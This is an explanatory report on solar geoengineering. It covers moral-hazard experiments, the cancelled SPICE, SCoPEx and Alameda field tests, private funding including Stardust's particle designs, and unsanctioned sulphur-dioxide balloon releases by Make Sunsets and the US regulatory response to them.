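
*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2015) reports the first experiment to test actual behaviour. In it, 658 Germans each received €10, which they could keep or partly spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Each €1 offset covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Beforehand, everyone read about climate change. One group also read about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), and another read an equally long text with more about climate change.

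People who read about SAI bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 for those who read only the basic text and 4.22 for those who read the longer one. These differences were not statistically significant. After adjusting for attitudes, education and other factors, the researchers found that reading about SAI increased purchases by about 0.8 offsets. The adjusted result is less reliable than it looks, because participants answered some of the attitude questions after reading the text and buying offsets. The researchers also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who completed the study, mostly because they finished too quickly or answered "don't know" to a key question.

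By rough calculation, the unadjusted result is compatible with anything from a 3% fall in offset purchases to a 33% rise, so a large drop is unlikely. Even people who thought SAI would be effective did not buy fewer offsets.

Merk and colleagues suggest that people bought more offsets because they saw SAI as a threat and wanted to make its use less likely. Learning about SAI left 42% of readers more alarmed about climate change and 3% less alarmed. But people who were no more alarmed and people who accepted laboratory research on SAI also bought more offsets, so fear is probably not the whole explanation.

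Support for climate policy may matter more than private purchases. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked Americans how they would vote on a proposed national carbon tax. Those who had received information about solar geoengineering were significantly more likely to support the tax. However, the tax was easier to support because respondents did not actually have to pay it.

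Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tested whether reading about solar geoengineering changed 2,284 Americans' stated support for climate action or their behaviour. To hide the study's purpose, they mixed the climate text with texts on abortion and gene editing. Some participants read about solar geoengineering, some about ordinary mitigation and some about racism instead of climate change. The researchers then measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petition links, support for a carbon tax and intentions to reduce emissions. Information about solar geoengineering had no detectable effect, and further tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter. But the participants were giving away less than 50 pence each, so the study shows little about larger sacrifices.

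In a Facebook experiment that reached about 340,000 people, Merk and Wagner (2023) found that messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal mostly had the same effect as ordinary climate messages on people's willingness to support a large American environmental group. The exceptions were messages with extreme framings or messengers, so people may react differently to a politician who promises a cheap fix than to a researcher's balanced description.

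However, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite a 2019 experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for mitigation. The size of the reduction depended on how the text described the technology. Together, the experiments make a large, general loss of public concern unlikely, but they do not rule out smaller losses or losses caused by particular messages.

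### What experiments can show about governments

Individual behaviour affects government policy mainly through public opinion. If voters do not turn against carbon taxes when they learn about SAI, a government will find it harder to justify abandoning those taxes. But governments also have to consider budgets, employment and lobbying, which do not affect someone deciding whether to buy a €1 offset. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers or interest groups might still reduce their efforts because of SAI.

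The experiments also measure reactions to a single text about a technology nobody is using. Decades of successful cooling could have a different effect. If SAI held the temperature steady while carbon dioxide accumulated, voters would no longer feel the warming that now gives them a reason to demand cuts.

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) asked groups of players to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the "policymaker", decided whether the group would use geoengineering. The other players, the "citizens", did not reduce their mitigation when geoengineering was available. But the policymakers were reluctant to use it because they expected the citizens to do less, as Kline (2022) explained in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering*. The policymakers'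 mistaken fear of moral hazard therefore did harm in the game.

*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* describes another game, run by Todd Cherry and colleagues, in which players with different interests could invest in mitigation and, in some versions, deploy solar geoengineering. Average investment in mitigation rose when deployment was possible, which is consistent with players wanting to avoid deployment by others.

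Neither game includes a government that must win an election or an industry whose profits depend on the decision. A better test would track what governments do as SAI becomes more familiar, but SAI's effect would be hard to separate from those of fuel prices, recessions and changes of government.

### Political use of the idea

Horton, in *Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis*, distinguishes between two groups. The first is people who reduce their efforts because they wrongly believe SAI can replace mitigation. The second is fossil fuel interests or ideological opponents of climate policy, who might promote SAI as an alternative to costly cuts. The second group could use SAI to justify waiting as long as it sounded plausible, even if they neither believed in it nor wanted it deployed. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will "surely" exploit the idea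 in this way.

Some politicians and writers have already argued for geoengineering as an alternative to emission cuts. In June 2008, while the US Senate was considering a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, urged readers to oppose it. He presented geoengineering as a way to deal with global warming for a few billion dollars a year without penalising ordinary Americans. The bill failed that week, but the debate was mostly about the bill's cost, and there is no good reason to think geoengineering changed the result.

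A year later, the bestselling book *SuperFreakonomics* brought a similar comparison to a much larger audience. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* cites the book's claim that putting sulphur in the atmosphere would be far cheaper than the alternatives. The claim is roughly right about direct costs but misleading as a reason not to cut emissions.

In July 2026, a former Trump adviser said that embracing solar geoengineering research might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline, and openly presented this as an attraction. This is clearer evidence of a political motive than any survey can provide, but it is only one person's argument. In The Jordan Times, Acemoglu describes a less overt motive, suggesting that politicians who do not want to disrupt coal communities may welcome any reason to doubt that wind and solar power will be enough.

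These cases show that some people use SAI to argue for slower emission cuts, but not that any government has cut emissions less as a result. Such an effect would be hard to establish because governments were delaying climate policy long before most politicians had heard of SAI.

Governments could try to protect mitigation by allowing SAI to progress only if emissions are cut. Merk and colleagues cite public discussions in which participants wanted such a condition. The condition would give supporters of SAI a reason to press for mitigation, but a government would face the same commitment problem as with a future carbon tax. If emissions stayed high and a severe heatwave struck, the government would face great pressure to drop the condition, and companies deciding whether to invest in clean energy would know that in advance.

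## Field experiments that were stopped, from SPICE to SCoPEx

Fear that research will weaken climate policy or lead to deployment has helped stop field experiments. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* counts three cancelled experiments, in Britain, Sweden and California, none of which could have changed the climate.

### SPICE

In September 2011, British university scientists announced what they called the country's first field test of a geoengineering technology. The £1.6 million project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), would float a tethered helium balloon a kilometre up and pump water to it through a hose. A few dozen litres would emerge as mist and evaporate before reaching the ground, according to *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe 2015).

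The engineers wanted to measure how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. According to The Conversation, they would use the results to check computer models, which would then help them design a 20-kilometre version able to carry reflective particles to the stratosphere. The test concerned delivery equipment and would have provided no information about effects on ozone or rainfall, which other parts of the project studied with models and laboratory work.

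ETC Group led a campaign against the test, with support from Friends of the Earth. The research councils funding SPICE had also required the team to pass a "stage gate", a review by an outside panel, before launching. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) reports that the panel's verdict was "pass pending". The funders postponed the planned October 2011 launch so that the team could consult interested parties.

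*Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) gives an insider's account of the consultation on the SPICE test, since Matthew Watson led the project. The consultation consisted of 29 interviews and a workshop with campaigners, scientists and others. Participants largely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk but needed more debate. One accepted that the trial was safe but said it "was being done for a reason, and the reason is risky". The organisers sought critical but constructive voices, so the interviews do not show what the British public as a whole thought.

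It then emerged that, before anyone proposed SPICE, the consultant Peter Davidson had applied to patent the balloon technology with two Cambridge engineers who later joined the project, one of them Hugh Hunt. The two engineers were named as inventors but held no rights, and all the project's partners had agreed to publish their results and not to profit from them. But most of the team heard the details only a year into the project. In a statement reproduced in *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*, Watson described "significant discomfort" among team members. The research councils began an external investigation, and in May 2012 the team called off the test.

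The patent probably turned a long delay into a cancellation. SRM360 presents it as the decisive cause, but Watson and Hunt gave other reasons. Watson also cited the lack of international rules for such research, and argued that further delay would amount to cancellation because the data would lose their value to the rest of the project. Hunt blamed the main funder for never giving the go-ahead, and told Physics World that the team had "had enough of waiting".

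The modelling and laboratory work continued. According to *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026), Watson's group in Bristol now has money from ARIA, the British agency that funds outdoor cooling experiments, to develop drones that fly through volcanic eruptions.

### SCoPEx

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have released particles in the stratosphere itself. Dykema, Keith and colleagues proposed it in *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* (2014) because models and laboratory work might miss unknown chemistry. A balloon fitted with propellers would release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material at about 20 kilometres, forming a plume a kilometre long and 100 metres wide. It would then fly back and forth through the plume, if possible for more than 24 hours.

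The Harvard team planned to start with calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone. It should absorb less heat than sulphate and might destroy less ozone. But it does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knows how it would react there. The instruments would have measured how the number of particles changed, how the particles scattered light and how they affected air chemistry. The Keutsch Group, led by the chemist Frank Keutsch, left open the possibility of releasing sulphate later.

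The new balloon platform needed a trial flight first. The team planned one for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, without particles or equipment to release them. It chose Sweden because an American operator had dropped out and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation could launch that summer and bring the balloon down over almost empty land.

That land is part of the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and neighbouring parts of Finland and Russia. The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee to demand that it cancel the flight. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Council objected to the technology as a whole, which it said entailed "risks of catastrophic consequences". Opponents also argued, in Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish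 Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight*, that the flight's purpose was to prepare for releasing particles later. They were right about this, since the team itself said that the timing of the release depended on the trial.

Harvard had set up the advisory committee in 2019. Its members began with "a blank piece of paper", according to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, and decided to review the project's finances, scientific and technical merit, legality and engagement with the public. In March 2021 the committee recommended suspending the flight until fuller public engagement had taken place in Sweden, including with Indigenous people, and the team agreed.

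Accounts differ on who cancelled the launch. Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) names the Swedish Space Corporation, while SRM360 names the Swedish government. The Swedish state owns the corporation, which may explain the difference.

SCoPEx never flew. The team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and on 18 March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment. Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, expected other researchers to reuse the platform for work unrelated to solar geoengineering. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the failure to environmentalists and Indigenous residents, but the pandemic and difficulty finding a balloon operator had also delayed the project.

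On the day of the announcement, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) published its final report and disbanded. It recommended that Harvard set clear criteria for any future launch, consult the communities near the launch site, and create a new oversight process if the university continued with solar geoengineering research. Shuchi Talati, a committee member, thinks Harvard created the committee too late. She explains in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* that the experiment had been under way for a few years by then, and that the committee was meant to oversee a test in the United States.

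### Alameda

In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying fine sea salt across the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They were testing a sprayer for marine cloud brightening and did not try to brighten any clouds. According to Smithsonian magazine, particle size matters because large particles can cause more rain and very small ones have no noticeable effect.

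The city learned of the project late and ordered a halt after news reports about it. It announced the order on 4 May, citing possible health concerns, and said the experiment violated the museum's lease. Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that the city's own experts then found little or no risk. The city council still voted unanimously, soon after midnight on 5 June, not to let the spraying resume.

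The council objected mostly to how the researchers had behaved. City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists the lack of notice to the city and the public, the failure to approach air and water regulators, the need for more analysis of health effects, and the closeness of the spray to visitors, especially young people. In *City of Alameda puts a stop*, the campaigners Hughes and Rangani (2024) also criticised the lack of public notice. The council could decide on the tests because the city is the museum's landlord. Its vote ended the tests on the Hornet but set no rule for cloud brightening anywhere else.

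### How small the releases were

| Test | Planned release | Ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | A few dozen litres of water | Less than a full bath |
| SCoPEx trial flight | Nothing | One of more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights a year |
| SCoPEx particle release | 0.1–2 kg of calcium carbonate | Less than the iron ballast that such balloons commonly drop |
| Alameda | Fine sea salt | Salt that breaking waves throw into the air |

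The Keutsch Group also said that any sulphate it released would be less than a typical airliner emits in one minute. That comparison seems to understate the largest release scientists had discussed. A workshop report, *Field experiments on solar geoengineering*, put the limit for SCoPEx at 1 kilogram of sulphur. Jet fuel is typically about 0.06% sulphur, so an airliner would have to cruise for roughly 15 to 40 minutes to emit that much. Sulphur released at 20 kilometres also stays up far longer than an airliner's exhaust, though a kilogram would still be harmless.

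Even much larger tests would have almost no physical effect. Reflective describes a possible release of 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, 5,000 times the weight of SCoPEx's largest planned release of calcium carbonate. That is less than 2% of what the world's aircraft emit in a day, and it would change the temperature by at most a hundred-thousandth of a degree. Cooling the planet by 1 °C would take about a million times as much every year. Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* argues that volcanic eruptions cannot replace such a test, because scientists know exactly what went into the air and where only in a controlled release.

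Direct physical danger therefore explains very little about why SPICE and SCoPEx ended. It played some part in stopping the Alameda experiment, where people could have breathed the spray, but the council's own experts were not alarmed.

### Tests that went ahead

Russian scientists led by Yuri Izrael carried out the earliest declared outdoor tests of solar geoengineering between 2008 and 2010. They released particles in the lower atmosphere, measured the effect on incoming sunlight and published results in 2009. They said they were studying stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), but the lower atmosphere is a poor substitute for the stratosphere because, according to SRM360, the two have little in common. SPICE, by contrast, planned to release only water.

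Some tests that were not described as geoengineering went ahead. In 2011 the E-PEACE project released particles over the eastern Pacific to study how clouds form, which is directly relevant to marine cloud brightening. Stilgoe and colleagues think that because its scientists did not call it geoengineering, it escaped some of the attention that SPICE received. In Australia, a team from Southern Cross University has sprayed sea salt over the Great Barrier Reef to try to cool the coral during heatwaves, and regards this as local adaptation. C2G (2023), an initiative on the governance of climate-altering technologies, listed the Australian tests as under way in the same update that reported the cancellations in Sweden and the United States.

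At least one small group released sulphur in the stratosphere while SCoPEx was on hold. The SATAN project launched balloons in 2021 and 2022, one of which released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide. Other researchers have questioned whether the flights had any scientific or engineering merit.

Tests under ARIA's programme have since had more formal approval. In December 2025, ARIA approved the project to thicken sea ice in the Canadian Arctic, which did its fieldwork the following winter. *First experiment to thicken Arctic ice with seawater shows promise* (Pare, 2026) reported encouraging results but serious doubt about whether the method could work on a large scale. ARIA also supports the Australian team, which plans more outdoor work. The programme's three other outdoor projects were still looking for sites in April 2026.

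One of those three would carry mineral dust to an altitude of 15 to 22 kilometres in a box beneath a balloon, expose it to the air for up to a few weeks, and bring all of it back. This could answer part of the question behind SCoPEx by showing how the stratosphere changes the dust, but not how loose particles collide and spread.

### Why the experiments failed

Poor consultation explains the Alameda case best, since the researchers started without telling the city. It explains Kiruna only partly. The team chose the site for its launch services, and the committee found the engagement with people in Sweden inadequate. But the Saami Council rejected the technology itself and asked for cancellation, so earlier meetings might have spared Harvard a public defeat but still not made the flight possible. The SPICE team consulted people at some length and found worries that no change to the balloon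 could have removed.

Those worries about a slippery slope from research to deployment had some basis in the case of SPICE, whose results would have helped to design a delivery system. SCoPEx was further from deployment. Its team chose a balloon partly because any real programme would probably use aircraft, and the experiment could have given reasons to reject calcium carbonate. But the workshop report had already outlined later flights lasting ten days, so opponents had reason to expect more than one small release.

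The comparison with E-PEACE suggests that people react more to a test's purpose than to its size, though it is only one comparison and the two projects differed in method and country. If this is right, the most candid teams will face the most opposition, which gives scientists a reason to describe their work vaguely.

A conflict of interest over a patent damaged SPICE but does not explain the other cases. SCoPEx was stopped even though its organisers seem to have learned from that dispute. Ten of its researchers promised not to file patents connected with the experiment, and the Harvard programme that helped fund it refused anonymous donations.

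All these problems were harder to resolve because no one had accepted authority to approve a test. SPICE's funders could release the money but could not supply the international rules whose absence troubled Watson. Harvard's advisory committee had no standing to speak for Sweden or the Saami. Several parties could stop each experiment, and approval from one would not have satisfied the others. An accepted authority might also have refused, as Alameda's council did over its own pier. ARIA's ice project is mild evidence that a clear procedure helps, though pumping seawater onto ice near communities that had agreed to it is much easier to defend than releasing particles in the stratosphere.

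Edward Parson and David Keith, one of the scientists behind SCoPEx, have proposed banning experiments large enough to have a noticeable environmental effect and letting those below a much lower size limit proceed freely. Stilgoe and colleagues reply that the public would not trust a limit drawn by scientists, because the dispute is about the experiments' purpose. SPICE supports their reply, since a size limit would probably have allowed the test without resolving the main objection to it.

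A rule based on purpose would be harder to apply. Governments would have to decide whether it covered cloud research such as E-PEACE, and scientists could avoid it by changing how they described their aims. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, who served on the SCoPEx committee, favour standardised or centralised oversight in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024). The next team would then not have to design its own oversight from scratch, but opponents of the technology would have no more reason to accept the result.

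### Whether the work moved to less open actors

The growth of Stardust, the start-up developing engineered particles, fits Talati's prediction that hostility to open research would leave the work to less open actors. The company had raised $75 million by September 2026 and wants governments as customers (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Chalmin, a researcher for the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, reports that the $60 million from investors was meant to pay for outdoor SAI experiments. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* lists the company but gives its experiment type as "undisclosed".

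The timing is weak evidence that the cancellations caused this growth. More than ten years passed between the end of SPICE and the large investment in Stardust, and investors had other reasons to be interested, including rising temperatures and the hope of selling to governments. Openly funded research also grew. ARIA announced its programme about a year after SCoPEx ended, and some of its money went to the former leader of SPICE. The cancellations may have delayed public research, but they did not prevent it from resuming.

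The clearer loss is independent evidence. SCoPEx never flew, so it produced no measurements of how calcium carbonate behaves 20 kilometres up. A government considering a company's mineral particles would therefore have to rely more on laboratory results and the company's own tests.

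## Private money and private releases

Private donors and investors have supplied about two-thirds of the money known to have gone into solar geoengineering. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) puts the total at $267 million through 2025. Philanthropy provided $102 million, governments $87.5 million and commercial investors $77.5 million. A few individuals have also released material into the sea or the stratosphere.

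### From Bill Gates to the large foundations

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was a very important donor in the field's early years. From 2007 he paid for the Fund for Innovative Climate and Energy Research, and two leading solar geoengineering scientists, David Keith and Ken Caldeira, directed its grants. Gates had put in at least $4.5 million by 2010. Keith later moved to Harvard, where Gates also gave to the research programme that helped fund SCoPEx. These were large sums at the time, since SRM360 found only $19.1 million of funding worldwide for 2011 to 2015.

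Solar geoengineering received $214 million in the five years to 2025, more than eight times as much after inflation. Gates now ranks tenth among its funders.

| Funder | Type | Spent and committed, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Stardust's investors | Commercial | 75.0 |
| UK government | Public | 64.2 |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | Philanthropic | 50.0 |
| Simons Foundation | Philanthropic | 50.0 |
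| US government | Public | 26.5 |
| Australian government | Public | 22.6 |
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic | 16.7 |
| LAD Climate Fund | Philanthropic | 10.1 |
| German government | Public | 10.1 |
| Bill Gates | Philanthropic | 9.7 |

Much of the philanthropic money comes from finance and technology. The founders of a London investment firm set up Quadrature, the hedge fund manager Jim Simons and his wife Marilyn created the Simons Foundation, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of a Facebook co-founder. These three foundations gave half of all philanthropic funding through 2025. Philanthropies have promised another $101 million for 2026 onwards. Governments have promised about half as much, all but $4 million of it from Britain.

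Chalmin attributes most of the increase in funding in 2025 to public funders, chiefly ARIA. Much of the disagreement with SRM360 seems to be about timing, because Chalmin counts grants in the year they are awarded, while SRM360 lists $49 million of British money as still to come. Even in Chalmin's figures, Stardust received about 40% of the money awarded in 2025.

Neither count can be complete. SRM360 relied on public records and information that organisations agreed to share. Where it knew only a project's total funding, it divided the money evenly among the funders. It found no evidence of fossil fuel money, but the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), a German foundation that publishes criticism of geoengineering, points out that philanthropies face few disclosure rules, so a donor could probably stay anonymous.

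### Whether donors distort the research

Critics worry that donors choose which questions are studied, which they can do without interfering with any results. For example, Clark and colleagues found that SAI could reduce the protein in maize, rice, wheat and soya, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (November'2025)*. Extra carbon dioxide lowers crop protein and warmth partly offsets the loss, so cooling the planet while carbon dioxide stays high would remove that offset. A donor who hoped to see SAI deployed would have little reason to fund that study and more reason to fund aircraft design.

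Donors also fund much of the public discussion. About half of all the money has gone to research, mostly at universities, and another 21% to nonprofits that raise awareness or campaign. A handful of foundations therefore strongly influence both the evidence and the people who explain it to governments.

Researchers can have a financial stake too. The patent dispute that damaged SPICE is the clearest case, but other ties are less direct. Keith founded a carbon removal company in which Gates invested, and Caldeira worked as an inventor with Intellectual Ventures, a patent-holding company that Gates backed. Caldeira has promised to give away any income from geoengineering patents. A scientist with no patents still benefits when the subject attracts grants, though this is true of every field. Campaigners against solar geoengineering also depend on donors. SRM360's total leaves out the Böll Foundation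 because solar geoengineering is a small part of the foundation's work.

Defenders of private funding say that donors stepped in because governments would not, and the record largely supports them. The German Environment Agency's *The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)* (2018) describes public money as limited for many years, with private money coming mostly from a few donors in the United States. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation invited proposals on geoengineering but funded none of them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Government Action*. Defenders can also point to disclosure, since the funding whose source SRM360 could not identify totalled less than $200,000, and Harvard's programme refused anonymous gifts.

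Disclosure lets outsiders look for bias, but it does not get neglected questions answered. More public money would help answer them if it came from several countries, because a change of government in Britain could now remove nearly all the public funding promised for the coming years.

In 2025 the parties to the London agreements on marine dumping proposed a test for legitimate marine geoengineering research, under which "economic interests do not influence the design, conduct, or outcome". Most foundations could pass a test like this because they have nothing to sell, but a company that hopes to supply an SAI programme would find it much harder.

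### Stardust and its particle

Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, two physicists who had worked at Israel's nuclear research centre, founded Stardust Solutions in 2023 with the astrophysicist Eli Waxman. It is a US company with a laboratory in Israel and about 25 employees. Awz Ventures, an investment firm with ties to defence agencies, led the first funding round of $15 million. Lowercarbon Capital, the climate fund of the technology investor Chris Sacca, led the second, of $60 million. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists fifteen backers, including Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family. Stardust has received 28% of all known funding for solar geoengineering.

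Stardust kept its material secret until May 2026, when it released several papers. *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* describes two designs. One is a sphere of amorphous silica, a form of silicon dioxide that manufacturers also add to food. The other has a calcium carbonate core, chosen for how it interacts with light, and a silica shell that controls how the particle reacts with the air. A layer of such particles would reflect about 1% of sunlight.

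The shell matters because solid particles can take up hydrogen chloride from the stratosphere and help turn it into forms of chlorine that destroy ozone. In laboratory work by Lostier and colleagues, amorphous silica reacted far less than calcite, the common crystalline form of calcium carbonate, according to Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), in *Weekly Solar Geoengineering Updates*. A separate modelling study also predicted that silica would do little harm to ozone, but called for experiments to confirm it. These results are encouraging, but they offer little evidence on whether the particles would clump together on release, which could greatly increase the number of flights needed.

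Stardust says it will not deploy the particles on its own initiative and will work only for governments. In April 2026 it published guiding principles and proposed requirements for safety and control. SRM360 asked outside experts about them in *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*. The company expects governments to create something like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It also promises to publish its results, including unfavourable ones.

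Outsiders still know little about the company's outdoor work. According to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (October'2025)* (2025), the company planned to release particles from aircraft at an altitude of about 18 kilometres as early as April 2026, but in May 2026 SRM360 still had no information on the dates or location of any test.

### Why the company's pledge is not enough

Stardust's investors will make money only if somebody buys the product, and its main use is deployment. Stardust staff and their adviser expect a full programme to cost $100 billion a year. If a company earned 1% of that, it would take in $1 billion annually, more than thirteen times everything Stardust has raised. Even if Stardust's scientists are entirely honest, a company with this financial interest cannot be a neutral judge of whether its particles are safe or whether the world needs them.

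Drug companies have the same conflict of interest when they pay for trials of their own medicines, but they answer to a regulator. Stardust wrote its own rules because nobody else had written any for it. That is better than having no rules, but the company's owners could change them or sell the company.

Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official whom Stardust hired to advise on governance, later criticised the company's conduct. He warned that without strong rules, a billionaire close to a government, especially the US government, could start cooling the planet without international agreement. Duncan McLaren, a researcher at American University, compares Stardust's approach to defence procurement, in which a supplier develops a system in secret and the public has no part in the decision.

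Stardust's promise to work only for governments offers less protection than it seems, because a single government could be the customer. A state that could not develop SAI quickly might be able to buy much of what it needs, including the particles, the equipment to disperse them and the monitoring. Stardust could refuse to sell without broad international approval, which would be a real safeguard if a binding contract required it. Expecting governments to agree on a treaty is a much weaker safeguard.

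Private investment has produced a candidate material that might do less damage than sulphur, at no cost to taxpayers. Independent laboratories could now test the published designs, and a public body could fund that work without giving Stardust any role in choosing the tests.

### Acting first

In 2012, the American entrepreneur Russ George showed that a private actor could carry out an ocean release before any authority intervened. That July, his team spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate from a fishing boat in the Pacific, west of the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii. The Indigenous village of Old Massett had voted to pay for it, hoping that the iron would feed plankton, bring back salmon and earn carbon credits. A large bloom followed, but nobody could show how much carbon it had locked away. The release became widely known only in October.

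Ocean fertilisation removes carbon dioxide rather than reflecting sunlight, but the case resembles later balloon launches because the organisers hoped to sell credits for a benefit they could not measure. The villagers had consented, but they shared the ocean they altered with other people.

In September 2022, the British researcher Andrew Lockley launched a balloon carrying sulphur dioxide from south-east England as part of his SATAN project. He wanted to test a cheap balloon that could be recovered and reused. The public learned of the flight about six months later.

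In April 2022 Luke Iseman, a former director of hardware at the start-up investor Y Combinator, released two balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico. The balloons carried no instruments, so nobody knows whether they reached the stratosphere. Iseman then founded Make Sunsets with Andrew Song to sell "cooling credits".

After reports of the launches, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments (ECOticias, *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico*, 2026), objecting that nobody had given notice or obtained consent. SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”* reports that no details of a ban had appeared more than two years later. Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada and California.

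### What a cooling credit buys

Make Sunsets fills latex balloons with hydrogen and sulphur dioxide. The balloons burst at about 23 kilometres and release the gas. The company says one gram of sulphur dioxide offsets one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. This figure is discussed in a Metabunk forum thread, *EPA goes after Make Sunsets*.

That exchange rate seems to overstate the cooling. By the IPCC's central estimate, 1 °C of warming corresponds to about 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and in models it takes 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year to cancel that warming. This works out to roughly 4 to 7 grams of sulphur dioxide a year for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The figure for a few small balloons could be lower, because droplets merge less when there are fewer of them.

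A bigger problem is that the credit covers only one year, while part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years. A buyer who took a flight because the credit seemed to cancel its emissions would leave the planet warmer than if they had not flown, unless someone kept buying credits for centuries.

By April 2025 the company had launched 147 balloons and sold 128,000 credits, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*. Outsiders largely have to rely on the company's own figures for how much it releases, and those figures vary. Iseman told Inside Climate News that the biggest balloons held under 2 kilograms of sulphur dioxide, but he gave SRM360 a figure of 3.1 kilograms.

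### The American response

On 14 April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information from Make Sunsets under the Clean Air Act. In the letter, a senior official in the agency's air office gave the company 30 days to reply and mentioned possible fines (Tardif, 2025). In an announcement the next day, the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, called the business an example of "climate extremism" (EPA, 2025). The announcement also said that Mexico had banned Make Sunsets, a claim the agency later corrected.

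Critics of the company were unimpressed by the letter. Tracy Hester, who teaches environmental law at the University of Houston, told SRM360 that the Clean Air Act does not directly apply to the launches and offers no clear way to regulate them. The climate scientist Daniele Visioni noted that some American coal plants emit more than 20 tons of sulphate a day. A month before the letter, Zeldin had announced 31 actions to loosen environmental rules.

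Green Prophet's *Make America cool again, says Make Sunsets* reported that Make Sunsets answered with help from two former EPA lawyers and launched five more balloons that month. In July 2025, EPA called the amount released "extraordinarily low" but said it was reviewing whether it had any power to stop the launches or whether Congress or another agency would have to act. EPA has announced no penalty or order since.

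Federal law requires anyone who modifies the weather to report it to NOAA, and NOAA's lawyers concluded that this includes solar geoengineering. An audit published in 2026 by the GAO, the congressional watchdog, found the reporting system weak. Officials do not look for unreported activity and learned of one solar geoengineering operator only from outside sources. They have never fined anyone for failing to report. Of 1,084 reports in the public database in February 2025, four described solar geoengineering. The form calls for a map of the target area and an untreated area for comparison, which makes little sense for particles that would spread around the world. Some of the EPA officials involved in the demand to Make Sunsets had not known the database existed.

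Money may limit Make Sunsets more than the law does. In May 2025 the company earned $9,414 and spent $40,135. That November it announced a US patent on a reusable balloon system, with a free and irrevocable licence for anyone who releases less than a ton a year. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company had 13 months of cash left.

### What harm so little sulphur can do

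None of these releases could have had a measurable effect on the climate.

| Source | Sulphur dioxide, tonnes |
|---|---|
| SATAN balloon, 2022 | 0.0004 |
| Largest Make Sunsets balloon, by Iseman's higher figure | 0.003 |
| All Make Sunsets releases to May 2025 | About 0.1 |
| Cooling of 0.1 °C, each year | 0.8–1.6 million |
| Cooling of 1 °C, each year | 8–16 million |

The sulphur dioxide that Make Sunsets had released by May 2025 would cool the planet by about a hundred-millionth of a degree. The 2022 Hunga eruption released an estimated 0.4 to 0.7 million tonnes, at least four million times as much as the company had, and cooled the surface by only about 0.05 °C, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)*. The local risk is also small, although sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs and one balloon in Mexico burst at ground level when it hit a barbed-wire fence.

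The political harm is harder to measure. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an environmental group that supports publicly funded research, calls Make Sunsets "a dangerous distraction" from serious science. Mexico's announcement shows how the launches could hinder such research, since it covered solar geoengineering experiments in general, including any a university might have proposed with full consultation. Conspiracy theories about aircraft trails already encourage the suspicion that people are secretly treating the sky, and unannounced launches give it some substance. It is less clear that the launches have held back research overall, because funding grew rapidly afterward.

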